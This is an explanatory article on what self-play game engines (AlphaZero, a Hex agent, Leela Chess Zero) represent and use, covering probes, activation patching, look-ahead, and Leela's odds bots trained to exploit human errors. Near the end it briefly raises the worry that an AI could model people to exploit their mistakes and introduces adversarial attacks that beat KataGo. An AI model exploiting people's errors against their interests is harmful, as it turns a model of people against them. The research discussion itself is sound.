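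The chess judgement therefore comes almost entirely from the self-play network, and some of it is lost when it is put into words. With a gap of 290 points, the Leela network should score about 84% against Queen. Playing strength is also only a partial check on the explanations, because a language model could read the right move from the network and then add a reason that a human commentator might give, whether or not that reason had anything to do with the network's choice. Schut and colleagues avoided this risk by showing the players AlphaZero's own lines without commentary, so the players had to work out the reasons themselves.

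That approach may not transfer to other fields. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, about what people can learn from neural networks, which MIT Technology Review published in November 2026. Been Kim, one of Schut's co-authors at Google DeepMind, has redirected her research towards teaching people what machines have learned, and Huckins presents the grandmaster study as a test of whether this can be done. She finds it hard to judge how fully the players understood the concepts. She also points out that science has no obvious equivalent of the chess puzzle, which has a definite position and a best move for the learner to find.

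Scientists also need more from an explanation than chess players do. A grandmaster who has learned how AlphaZero handles a position can win with that approach, even if the idea is hard to put into words. Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher who applies AI to physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand, a prospect he calls the "dystopia of future science". He thinks more tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into parts small enough for people to follow.

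## Hex and Leela Chess Zero: whether the engines use what they represent

The probes and the grandmasters' lessons could not show whether AlphaZero's network relies on a concept when it chooses a move. Outside researchers have tested for such reliance in public engines built on the same method. They either compared what a network represents with how it plays or altered its activations.

### Hex: comparing the probes with the play

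In Hex, two players take turns filling the hexagonal cells of a board. Black tries to build a chain from top to bottom, and White from left to right. There are no captures and no draws. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Charles Lovering, Jessica Zosa Forde and colleagues at Brown University studied 21 training checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style agent that Andy Jones had built for a 9 × 9 board.

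The nine concepts come from strategy guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, a pair of stones that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can connect the stones by filling the other. Other concepts describe moves to avoid, such as filling a dead cell, which can't affect the result whichever player fills it.

For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards. Some contained the pattern, and the others had the same pieces scattered at random. They fitted linear probes to each layer's activations, then did the same with boards whose cells they had rearranged by a fixed random rule. These boards carry the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. They scored each concept by how much better the probe did on the original boards.

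They also built 100 positions per concept to test the agent's play. In the bridge test, the opponent attacks the bridge and will complete a winning chain unless the player replies correctly. Dead cells have no winning reply, so the researchers let the agent play on against itself and checked whether it wasted a move on a dead cell.

By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for all the helpful patterns, and the probes could detect them. Its play began to improve about halfway through training, before the probes did. The researchers dated the start of each improvement to the first 5% rise over the initial value. The agent also passed the tests using search before its policy could pass them alone.

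An agent can use a bridge before its network represents one, because defending a bridge takes only a short calculation and the search can find cell B by trying moves. The policy then learns to copy the search, and the pattern becomes readable in the network. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search seems to find the concepts first and the network learns them later.

Passing the test with search is therefore weak evidence of a concept, because a search with no information about bridges could pass too. The policy's later success is better evidence. The exact order in which test results and probe accuracy improve shouldn't carry much weight, since a 5% rise in tests passed and a 5% rise in probe accuracy needn't reflect equal amounts of learning.

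The agent never fully mastered dead cells. At the end of training, it still made pointless moves in about a quarter of the tests, and the probes detected these concepts less accurately. Training rewards only the result, and a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already won, so these moves are weaker evidence of a gap in understanding than they would be in a human player. People probably value the concept partly because it saves them from thinking about useless moves. The agent learned the human concepts that decide games more thoroughly than this one, which mostly makes play tidier.

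The layer where a concept was easiest to read depended on how soon it mattered. The last layers best represented a bridge that was already linked to both edges and would win at once if used, while the middle layers best represented one that was useful only for a longer plan. This may help explain why Lomasov and colleagues found that chess themes such as control of the centre faded in their transformer's late layers, since most of those themes are long-term advantages.

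The Hex network also started with less knowledge of its board than AlphaGo Zero did. It received the cells as a flat list that didn't show which ones touched. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, its first layer represented neighbouring cells similarly, almost exactly matching the real board. It began to learn this geometry only after its play had started to improve.

Lovering and colleagues did not alter the network's activations, so they couldn't show that failing to recognise a pattern causes a failure to use it. All their tests of helpful patterns also involved stopping a chain that was about to win, so a general tendency to block might explain some of the network's success.

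A bridge involves a prediction about opponents in general. Its two stones will connect even against perfect play, so the player doesn't need to know whether the opponent is a beginner or an expert.

### How Leela Chess Zero learned

Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer-run engine built on AlphaZero's method. It began as Gary Linscott's adaptation of Leela Zero, a Go engine. A team around Alexander Lyashuk soon rewrote it for speed, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. Its developers used convolutional networks until 2022, when they switched to transformers.

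According to Leela Chess Zero's wiki, the "Zero" means that nobody added human knowledge beyond the rules. In the official training runs, each network plays games that the next one learns from. Volunteers also train networks on the stored games alone, and Leela Chess Zero's developers report that this usually produces stronger networks. The data are open, and Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) welcomes their use in Stockfish.

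The three studies of look-ahead below all examine one network, T82, or a slightly modified copy of it. T82 has 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that it learned from searches by an earlier Leela network and didn't play its own training games. Its training targets were still search results, as in AlphaZero, not human moves.

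Human opening theory might also have entered training through opening books, which are prepared lists of opening moves, often drawn from human practice. An engine can start its training games from such a book. Leela Chess Zero's *whats going on with training* (2019) describes a side experiment in which a volunteer planned to train a network on several hundred thousand games begun from a fixed book. In the TalkChess thread *Fixing the LC0 imbalance defect* (2020), Dietrich Kappe recalls later trials in the runs T60 and T72 and writes that the books "didn't seem to help".

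It's hard to rule out entirely that an opening book was used in the runs leading to T82, because Leela's runs build on one another. T80, for example, began in April 2022 from a network trained on T79's games. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* mentions no book when it describes Leela's self-play. The engine varies its openings by sampling moves at random early in the game, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Even if an earlier run had used a book, the book would have affected which positions the engine practised, while the engine's own search still chose the moves to learn from.

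Leela has had help that AlphaZero didn't. The 2019 post describes a network trained with "rescoring" from databases of solved endgames, which supply the correct result once seven or fewer pieces remain. T82 also receives a table of the squares a piece could reach in one move from each square. Both come from the rules of chess and contain nothing about how people play.

The test positions came from human games. Jenner and colleagues used puzzles from Lichess, whose software finds them by analysing people's games. The two later studies of look-ahead used puzzles from the same collection.

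### Activation patching

A transformer like T82 keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can interfere with one square at a time. In activation patching, they run the network on a "clean" position and on a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that makes the best move bad. They then rerun the clean position, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted run and let the rest of the calculation continue as usual. If the network now gives the best move a much lower probability, the original activations at that square held information the network was using.

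Jenner and colleagues measure the effect in log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability the policy gives the correct move. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0. If patching lowers the log odds by 1.88, a move that started at 50% falls to 13%, and one that started at 90% falls to 58%.

The choice of corruption matters because an experiment that used an obvious change, such as a new pawn attacking the square where a piece is about to land, might detect only a simple rule about attacked squares. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated hundreds of small changes for each position. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the best move to below 10% while barely affecting a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters, then chose the one that affected the weaker network least.

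### Evidence that the network looks ahead

Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether Leela's network looks ahead when it runs without search. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles in which only one move wins at each of the solver's turns. They discarded puzzles in which the weak network gave any of these winning moves a probability above 10%, and kept only those in which Leela gave each of them at least 50%. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's first reply at least 50%, so that there was one fairly obvious line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

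In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Each side's turn counts as a move, so the rook move is the third. The corrupted version differs at h6. In the early layers, where the two runs had hardly diverged on other squares, patching h6 had the greatest effect. In the middle layers, the greatest effect came from patching h4, where the rook would land two turns after the knight move. In the late layers, it came from patching g6, where the knight was about to go.

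The same pattern held across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Patching the most influential of the about 61 remaining squares in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55.

The paper also identifies an attention head in layer 12 as a likely route for the information. An attention head is a part of a transformer that passes information between squares, with a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. This head often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the weight for that pair to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

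Other heads link squares in the pattern of a knight's, bishop's or rook's moves. Jenner and colleagues took the heads that match the piece making the third move and stopped them from passing information out of the square where it lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, which suggests that the network uses the matching heads to work out what the piece would do after landing.

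Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. Unlike the probes in earlier studies, it compares pairs of squares, and it is given the first move's landing square. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. The third move's landing square can therefore be read from the network, and the patching results show that the choice of the first move depends on information stored at that square.

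Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles to make look-ahead likely, and they don't claim the network uses it in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17%.

### Longer plans and competing moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for moves further ahead in the same network. In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move. Patching the seventh move's landing square had only a small effect, and a probe could read that move only slightly better from this network than from a random one, so seven moves is probably near the limit. The layer-12 head responded to similar patterns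 of landing squares whether they occurred on moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, which suggests a fairly general mechanism rather than a separate one for each distance.

Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line in each puzzle, which left open whether the network compares alternatives. To test this, Cruz searched more than four million puzzles for cases where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Only about 600 met this and the other conditions. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network compares plans and a plan loses support when information about its continuation is removed.

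The evidence here is thinner, since the groups for which Cruz plots results contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each. Cruz also acknowledges that none of these methods can settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. That distinction matters less for whether the network uses what it represents, because in either case information about later moves affects the move it chooses now.

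### When the network finds the answer and drops it

A network can also compute the right move and then play a different one. Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek document many such cases in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They took T82's activations after each layer, switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the policy output. This gave them the network's choice of move after each layer.

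In one puzzle, the solution is a knight sacrifice on g3 that forces checkmate. The earliest readings favour queen moves, and the next few layers favour captures. By layer 9 the network favours checks, and at layer 12 it favours repositioning a rook. Only the final output selects the knight move. Play also improves through the layers. In a tournament between them, those near the middle rated about 1,000 Elo and the complete network about 2,270.

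In other puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles. They collected 8,648 of these and 23,601 that the network solved, using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and roughly half of those are mates in two.

With 15 layers, one might rank the right move first by luck, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. A probe could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, the final output gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%. Zeroing the single weight in the layer-12 head cut this to 1.0%, so even the 5.8% depended on look-ahead. The final answer also tended to change very late, with the correct move still ranked first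 just before the last processing step in 63% of the forgotten puzzles.

The moves the network abandoned had something in common. Some 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. To measure this preference, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how the moves favoured by each layer would change a concept from Stockfish 8, such as king safety:

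Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(now)]

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and c is the concept's score. Suppose a layer gives 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 0.3 to one that reduces it by 20. Then Δc is 7 − 6, or 1, a slight preference for safety. Early and middle layers favoured moves that attacked the opponent's king, while late layers gave more weight to protecting the engine's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

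The researchers then pushed the network's activations in the opposite direction. The best setting, applied just before the last layer, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. The same adjustment recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger collection. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

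Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned habits of safe play override the calculation. Their evidence supports a causal role for caution, but besides restoring lost answers, the adjustment let the network solve 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. It may simply have made the network play more boldly on a test that rewards bold play. The result also doesn't show that the network stores a concept of "opponent threats", because the researchers chose the direction by its effect on the final moves.

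They did rule out one alternative explanation, that training had taught the network to prefer the wrong moves in these positions. When they ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93% of the visits on average, so the network would have learned to play the solution if the positions had come up in training. The complete engine also finds many of these moves when it has enough time to search, but it still makes mistakes. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) examined the errors of two earlier versions of Leela in endings with only three or four pieces and found types of position that caused problems even for the full engine.

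According to Sandmann and colleagues, the positions in the forgotten puzzles probably didn't come up in training. This may be because Lichess puzzles come from games between people, who often allow a winning sacrifice, whereas Leela learned from games against an opponent as strong as itself. A strong opponent rarely allows a sacrifice to work, so caution about sacrifices would make sense in those games. If Leela learned that caution, it has absorbed an assumption about how its opponents play that fits Leela better than it fits people. This explanation remains a guess, because Sandmann and colleagues didn't compare how often sacrifices succeed in self-play games and in human ones.

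### Whose reply the network represents

To plan a knight sacrifice followed by checkmate, the network has to allow for Black's reply. The evidence that it represents this reply is weaker than the evidence that it represents its own next move. Cruz's probes could predict where the opponent's replies (the second and fourth moves in the sequence) would land, often with high accuracy. But when no other move in the sequence landed on those squares, patching them had no significant direct effect on the first move. Jenner and colleagues likewise found that patching the second move's square had little effect.

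One of their explanations is that the reply was usually obvious, so the network had little to compute. Another is that the measurement may have missed the effect. If patching removed the information that Black could take the knight, the network would rate the knight move no lower, and the move's log odds wouldn't fall. A better experiment would use positions where a tempting move fails because of a single reply. If patching out that reply made the network choose the tempting move, its original choice must have depended on the reply.

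Cruz also found the opponent's fourth move harder to read from the network than the solver's fifth. Cruz suggests that the network may represent its opponent's plans less directly than its own. But the difference might come from the labels, because the solver has only one winning move at each turn, while a losing player may have several equally bad replies and the puzzle records only one.

Even a perfect probe of the reply wouldn't show whether Leela was representing a person's reply or its own. The label is the best move according to the puzzle's computer analysis. In Jenner and colleagues' set, it is also a move that a tiny network usually finds, and in most cases it captures a piece. A person would probably play it, and so would Leela. The puzzles come from human games, but the way they were selected removes most of the difference between the best reply and the human one. The mate-threat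 probe of AlphaZero had a similar limitation.

Leela's design is better evidence about whether it models its opponent. As in AlphaZero, the search takes the opponent's replies from the engine's own policy. The network's input labels pieces as the player's own or the opponent's, but it includes no name, rating or other description of the opponent. Nothing obvious in T82's training would have led it to play as if its opponent were weaker than itself, unlike the Leela networks trained to exploit human errors in odds games.

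The original T82 could have found clues about its opponent in the seven previous positions, which it received along with the current one. Recent blunders, for example, could reveal a weak player. Jenner and colleagues found that changing this history usually made little difference, although in some positions it changed the output a lot for reasons they couldn't identify. They then trained the network to do without the history, and the new version played as well as the original in games between the two. If T82 was using past moves to judge its opponent, this gave it little advantage against another copy of Leela, but games between copies are a poor test of that benefit.

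To test whether Leela models people, researchers would need positions where the best reply differs from the usual human reply. For example, the only good defence might be a quiet king move, while most people would take a pawn and lose. Researchers could use Maia, a network trained to imitate human players, to find many such positions and predict the mistakes. They could then check whether Leela's activations predict which mistake people make better than a list of the legal captures and checks does. They would also have to patch those activations and see whether Leela's own move changed, because the network might represent that the pawn is tempting without using that information to choose its move.

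## Leela's odds games: what adding a model of human opponents changes

In an odds game, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. A player who begins a knight or a queen down almost certainly loses against perfect play, so an engine can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. Odds games are therefore a more direct test than probes of whether a self-play engine can use knowledge of human error. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero have improved its odds play, first by configuring the search to model its opponent as weaker, and later by training networks against an imitation of human players.

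An ordinary engine plays these games badly because, like AlphaZero, it evaluates moves as if the opponent will reply as well as it would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quiet move has an expected score of 0.05 against anyone, while a sharp move scores 0 against the best reply and 0.8 after an error. If people err half the time, the sharp move has an expected score of 0.40 against them. The engine still plays the quiet move because it rates the sharp one at 0, its score against the best reply.

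In a normal game, the engine usually has good moves that work against any reply, but when it gives odds, almost every line loses against perfect play. Its estimates of its winning chances are then all close to zero, so they barely distinguish a complicated position from a simple one that any competent opponent would win.

Earlier engines did poorly when giving odds. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that even the best engines before 2023 could not consistently beat players rated above 2000. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) lists four matches in which Komodo or its successor, Komodo Dragon, started a knight down against a grandmaster, and the grandmasters won all four. These results are a baseline for earlier engines in general, but only a rough one for Leela.

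### Contempt: an opponent who is simply weaker

Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes the first improvement, called contempt. Leela's network estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The user enters one player's rating and the rating gap between the players, and the program rescales the three probabilities to fit. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, compares this to telling Leela that the opponent is 400 points weaker and asking for the openings with the best winning chances. Leela then favors sharper play, to a degree that depends on the gap.

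To take another invented example, the network might give Leela a 3% chance of winning a simplified ending and a 6% chance of winning a crowded middlegame. Rescaling for a 500-point gap might raise these figures to 5% and 35%, because a stronger player has more chances to outplay a weaker one in a crowded middlegame. The rescaled figures give the engine a good reason to keep the position complicated.

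Contempt leaves the policy unchanged, so the search still considers the replies that Leela would play and still finds tactics that a player of the entered rating would miss. If the best reply refutes the sharp move within a few moves, the search will find the refutation and reject the move as before. Contempt helps mainly when the search stops before the outcome is clear.

This method uses no records of human games. A gap of 500 points describes an opponent who plays worse than Leela, but not which mistakes people make, so contempt models a weaker opponent without modeling a human one. People did help to tune it, and Leela's developers thank Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster with long experience of odds games, for his advice on the settings.

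The developers put the first version, LeelaKnightOdds, on the website Lichess in November 2023. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) gives the assumed strengths as 2800 for the human and 3300 for Leela. After about 1,800 games, the developers estimated Leela's blitz strength at knight odds as 2700 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation (Leela Chess Zero, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*).

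That estimate was probably too high. In March 2024, the Czech grandmaster David Navara, whose FIDE blitz rating was 2688, beat this version with six wins, two draws and two losses. Ten games are too few to establish a rating, but the developers had already warned that few of the bot's earlier opponents were rated above 2500.

### Training against an imitation of people

In 2024, volunteers began fine-tuning existing Leela networks for odds games by training them further on narrower data. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the data as knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine "emulating strong human play", but does not name the engine.

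Later accounts suggest that Maia, the network that imitates human play, was involved. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the project at first used networks called Maia 1900, Maia 2200, Elite 1 and Elite 2, and that some members later trained their own. The developer known as notune says in *LeelaQueenOdds* that Maia 1900 produced the training data for the queen-odds network. Neither account states which of these networks trained the first knight-odds version.

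The first Maia came in nine versions, each trained to imitate players of a particular strength. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be taken, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time, according to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. Human blunders are partly predictable, so an engine that predicted them could set better traps.

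Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the training games, explains the procedure in the same discussion as Kaufman. A Leela network starts a piece down against a network that imitates human play, and the two never switch colours. The network being trained learns to give odds with one colour and to play like a person with the other. When its search later reaches the opponent's turn, its policy predicts moves a person might play, so the search can look for moves that people are likely to answer wrongly.

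The project has used 100,000 to 500,000 games per network, far fewer than the tens of millions in ordinary self-play training. The volunteers start from a network that already plays chess well, and Kaufman thinks starting from scratch would take millions of games.

The odds networks are no longer free of human data. Maia learned from human games, and its moves then shaped the odds networks, although Leela's volunteers didn't have to train the networks on those games directly.

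Fine-tuning also changed what the value means. According to notune, the queen-odds network rates its starting position as "completely equal", although its own side has no queen. This rating makes sense as a forecast of the result against an opponent like Maia 1900, though it would be absurd as a judgement about perfect play. For this reason, notune warns against using the network for ordinary games or analysis.

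### Why deeper search made the play worse

Searching more positions per move improved the new networks' odds play up to a point, but searching beyond that made it worse. Joshi puts the best limit at about 800 positions for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds.

This happened because the search favours good replies. The policy might first suggest a natural human error, but a longer search finds the correct defence and gives it more and more visits, until the engine is again planning for an opponent who makes no mistakes.

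Joshi's solution, search-contempt, leaves the search unchanged at the engine's own turns. At the opponent's turns, it runs the ordinary search until a position has received a set number of visits, N_scl. It then freezes the distribution and chooses each later reply a at random, with probability

P(a) = N_scl(a) / N_scl

where N_scl(a) is the number of those first visits that went to reply a. For the queen-odds network playing White, notune recommends a limit of 40. In the first invented example, suppose that 20 of the 40 visits went to the best reply and 20 to errors. An ordinary search would then turn towards the best reply, and the sharp move's average would sink towards 0. Search-contempt keeps dividing its visits equally, so the average stays near 0.40 while the engine looks further ahead for itself.

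Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

With ordinary search, the engine played worse when it searched 20,000 positions than when it searched 800. Search-contempt removed this decline. *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* (Kaufman, 2025) announced that the four main bots were using it from late February 2025. Joshi credits it with a gain of about 150 Elo points against people online, and notune credits it with about 200 points at queen odds.

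Search-contempt itself adds no human data. It preserves the network's initial replies, which are human-like if the network has trained against Maia. With an ordinary self-play network, they are the moves Leela would play with little search.

Joshi tried the second arrangement in normal chess, with both sides using search-contempt and a limit of five visits. In one game, White could have kept the position level but chose a pawn advance instead. The network's quick estimate after the advance was also about level, at 0.004, but the true value was about −0.82, close to a certain loss. White's search had used too weak a model of the opponent, one that misjudged the position as badly as White's own network did. Leela's volunteers have since reserved part of the odds bots' search for ordinary calculation, which Mcgowan says prevents most blunders of this kind.

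### Results against strong players

The table gives the main match results from the engine's side. A time limit of 3+2 means each player gets three minutes for the whole game, plus two seconds per move.

| Date | Engine | Opponent | Odds | Time limit | Wins, draws, losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Komodo Dragon | Three grandmasters | Knight | 15+10 | 3, 8, 10 | 33% |
| March 2024 | Leela with contempt | David Navara | Knight | Mixed, fast | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
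| By November 2024 | Fine-tuned Leela | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| December 2024 | Fine-tuned Leela | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mixed, fast | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
| January 2025 | Fine-tuned Leela | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| May 2025 | Fine-tuned Leela with search-contempt | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Mid-2025 | Fine-tuned Leela with search-contempt | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
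| November 2025 | Fine-tuned Leela with search-contempt | 17 club players and masters | Rook | 90+30 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

Marcogio9 compares the Lenderman match with Komodo Dragon's results at the same time limit. By the Elo formula, Leela performed about 280 points above Lenderman, and Komodo Dragon about 120 points below its opponents. This suggests a 400-point improvement, but only if the grandmasters were equally strong. The Lenderman match was also unofficial, and the two engines differ in far more than their modeling of human opponents.

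Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, so their matches against Leela make a better comparison. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) presents them as evidence that the specialised network improved Leela's play. Leela's score rose from 30% to 68%, equivalent to about 280 Elo points. In the 3+2 games, it rose from 25% to 80%, but there were only six of these against Navara and ten against Liang.

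Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, did better than either Lenderman or Liang because he had much more time to think. Kaufman and Uri Blass (2025) discuss his match in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Benjamin won the first two games. After the third, Kaufman's team raised the search from 20,000 positions per move to 30,000, and Leela won one of the remaining games and drew the other four. The day after the match, Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost to the same bot by 8.5 to 0.5 at 3+2.

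Nakamura scored only 2 out of 16 at knight odds, but his peers had done worse. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without winning any.

The November 2025 event gives the best evidence from slow games. Blass organised it in Jerusalem, with supervision and prize money to encourage serious play, and most online games have neither. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts the bot's performance at 2321, even though it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Against players in the world's top 50 at blitz, its performance at rook odds was 2909. The difference of nearly 600 points is somewhat larger than the usual gap of about 500 between human play at these speeds.

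Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, thinks the blitz results prove little. In the discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), he argued that people overlook simple things when they have only a few minutes. Kaufman agreed that a bot's rating would fall by several hundred points in slow games, but replied that longer matches are hard to arrange and make cheating harder to detect.

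Whittington is right that the blitz scores depend heavily on haste, and the Jerusalem results support him. But haste can't be the only cause, since players in Jerusalem had 90 minutes each and an extra rook and still lost more than half their games. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, according to Lichess's computer analysis. The bot usually reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious error made the game close.

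In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave a queen in exchange for a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the international masters and one grandmaster who played the first 300 games scored so badly that Kaufman lengthened the time limit from 3+0 to 3+1. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, eventually won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. The bot had no network trained for this handicap and used one trained for rook odds, so its skill carried over to positions with different missing pieces. A second challenge, at two-knight odds, opened on 21 March.

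### How much of the gain comes from knowing people

The fine-tuned networks differ from ordinary Leela in at least two ways. They were trained against human-like opponents and on thousands of games that begin with a piece missing. Ordinary Leela had never trained from such positions, so some of the improvement probably came from familiarity with them.

A problem with bishops shows how large this effect could be. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that when the developers removed one of an ordinary network's bishops, the network seemed to "hallucinate" it back into existence. It failed to account for the squares that the bishop would normally have protected and left weaknesses among its pawns. This is a mistake about chess, so practice in odds positions against any opponent could correct it.

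Some good odds strategy works against any opponent. A player who is behind should avoid even exchanges, because the same deficit matters more when fewer pieces remain. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) gives the example that being outnumbered 9 to 8 is better than being outnumbered 5 to 4. He also disagreed with a forum member who suggested that the bots' tricky style would probably fail against other engines. In tests against human-imitating bots, he had found the odds networks much better than normal engines at giving odds. He thought they were also clearly better against traditional engines, though by a smaller margin.

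If Kaufman is right, the part of the advantage that remains against traditional engines can't come from exploiting specifically human errors. The extra advantage against human-like opponents may come from a model of human opponents, but he doesn't give figures for either comparison. His team also chose between versions mainly by testing them against human-imitating networks, which would favour versions that suit such opponents.

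The volunteers also made other changes. Kaufman updated the opening book, partly based on results against people. The hardware and search limits improved too, and search-contempt was added after the first fine-tuned networks.

A cleaner experiment would fine-tune two copies of the same network from the same odds positions, one against Maia and the other against a weakened Leela that was as strong as Maia but made different mistakes. If the copy trained against Maia then scored better against people, with the same search and openings, the difference would measure how much it helps to model the mistakes people make. The existing results show that the full system works very well, but not how much each part contributes.

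According to Kaufman, contempt alone improved Leela's odds play, so the unmodified self-play engine was not allowing for a weaker opponent, even if it had some information about human mistakes. Leela's later training gave it a source of information about those mistakes, and search-contempt stopped the search from discarding that information.

Even the fine-tuned bots seem to model an average player, with little or no adjustment for the individual opponent. Leela's developers say that in Jerusalem the bot treated its opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. It therefore often allowed an early draw by repetition when the opening went badly, even against weaker players it would probably have beaten later. Stronger players tended to decline the draw.

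Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a system could use a model of people to exploit their mistakes. Leela's odds bots are a harmless example. They are trained to exploit human mistakes, an ability that ordinary self-play alone doesn't seem to have produced.

### A network that estimates the players' skill

A network trained directly on human games can learn about the players even when that isn't its training objective. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on 16 million Lichess games. The models learned to predict the next character in a text record of the moves, which included no board or explanation of the rules.

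Karvonen then fitted linear probes to activations from turns 25 to 35 to predict whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. The best probe of the larger model was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the same model with random parameters. A probe can therefore infer a fair amount about skill from the moves even when the model is untrained, but training made that information much easier to extract. Knowing a player's skill helps to predict moves, since a beginner and a master often play differently in the same position.

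Estimating the players' skill is of little use to a network in ordinary self-play, so we would expect a weaker result from a similar probe of Leela. Karvonen did not test a self-play network, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The comparison would also need a careful control, because a probe might recover a player's rating from a network that sees the previous positions and can distinguish good moves from bad ones, even if the network doesn't represent the player.

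Karvonen also tested whether the language model used its estimate. Subtracting the average activations for 2,000 games by weak players from the average for 2,000 games by strong players gave a "skill vector". Subtracting this vector from the larger model's activations cut its score against Stockfish's lowest level from 69.6% to 11.9%. That alone is weak evidence, because almost any damage to a network can make it play worse. Adding the vector raised the score only slightly, to 72.3%.

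The effect was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where adding the vector raised the model's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. A probe classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players. According to Karvonen, the unmodified model scored poorly because it inferred low skill from the random moves and continued the game as weak players would. An ordinary Leela network can also play badly in strange positions, as the missing bishops showed, but it is not trained to imitate the people who might have reached them.

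## KataGo: a superhuman Go engine that people can beat

Self-play teaches an engine to play against versions of itself. That left ordinary Leela networks poorly prepared for odds games, and it can also leave a superhuman engine vulnerable in even games, as it did with the Go engine KataGo. A program that loses to human beginners can beat KataGo almost every time, and people have learned to do the same.

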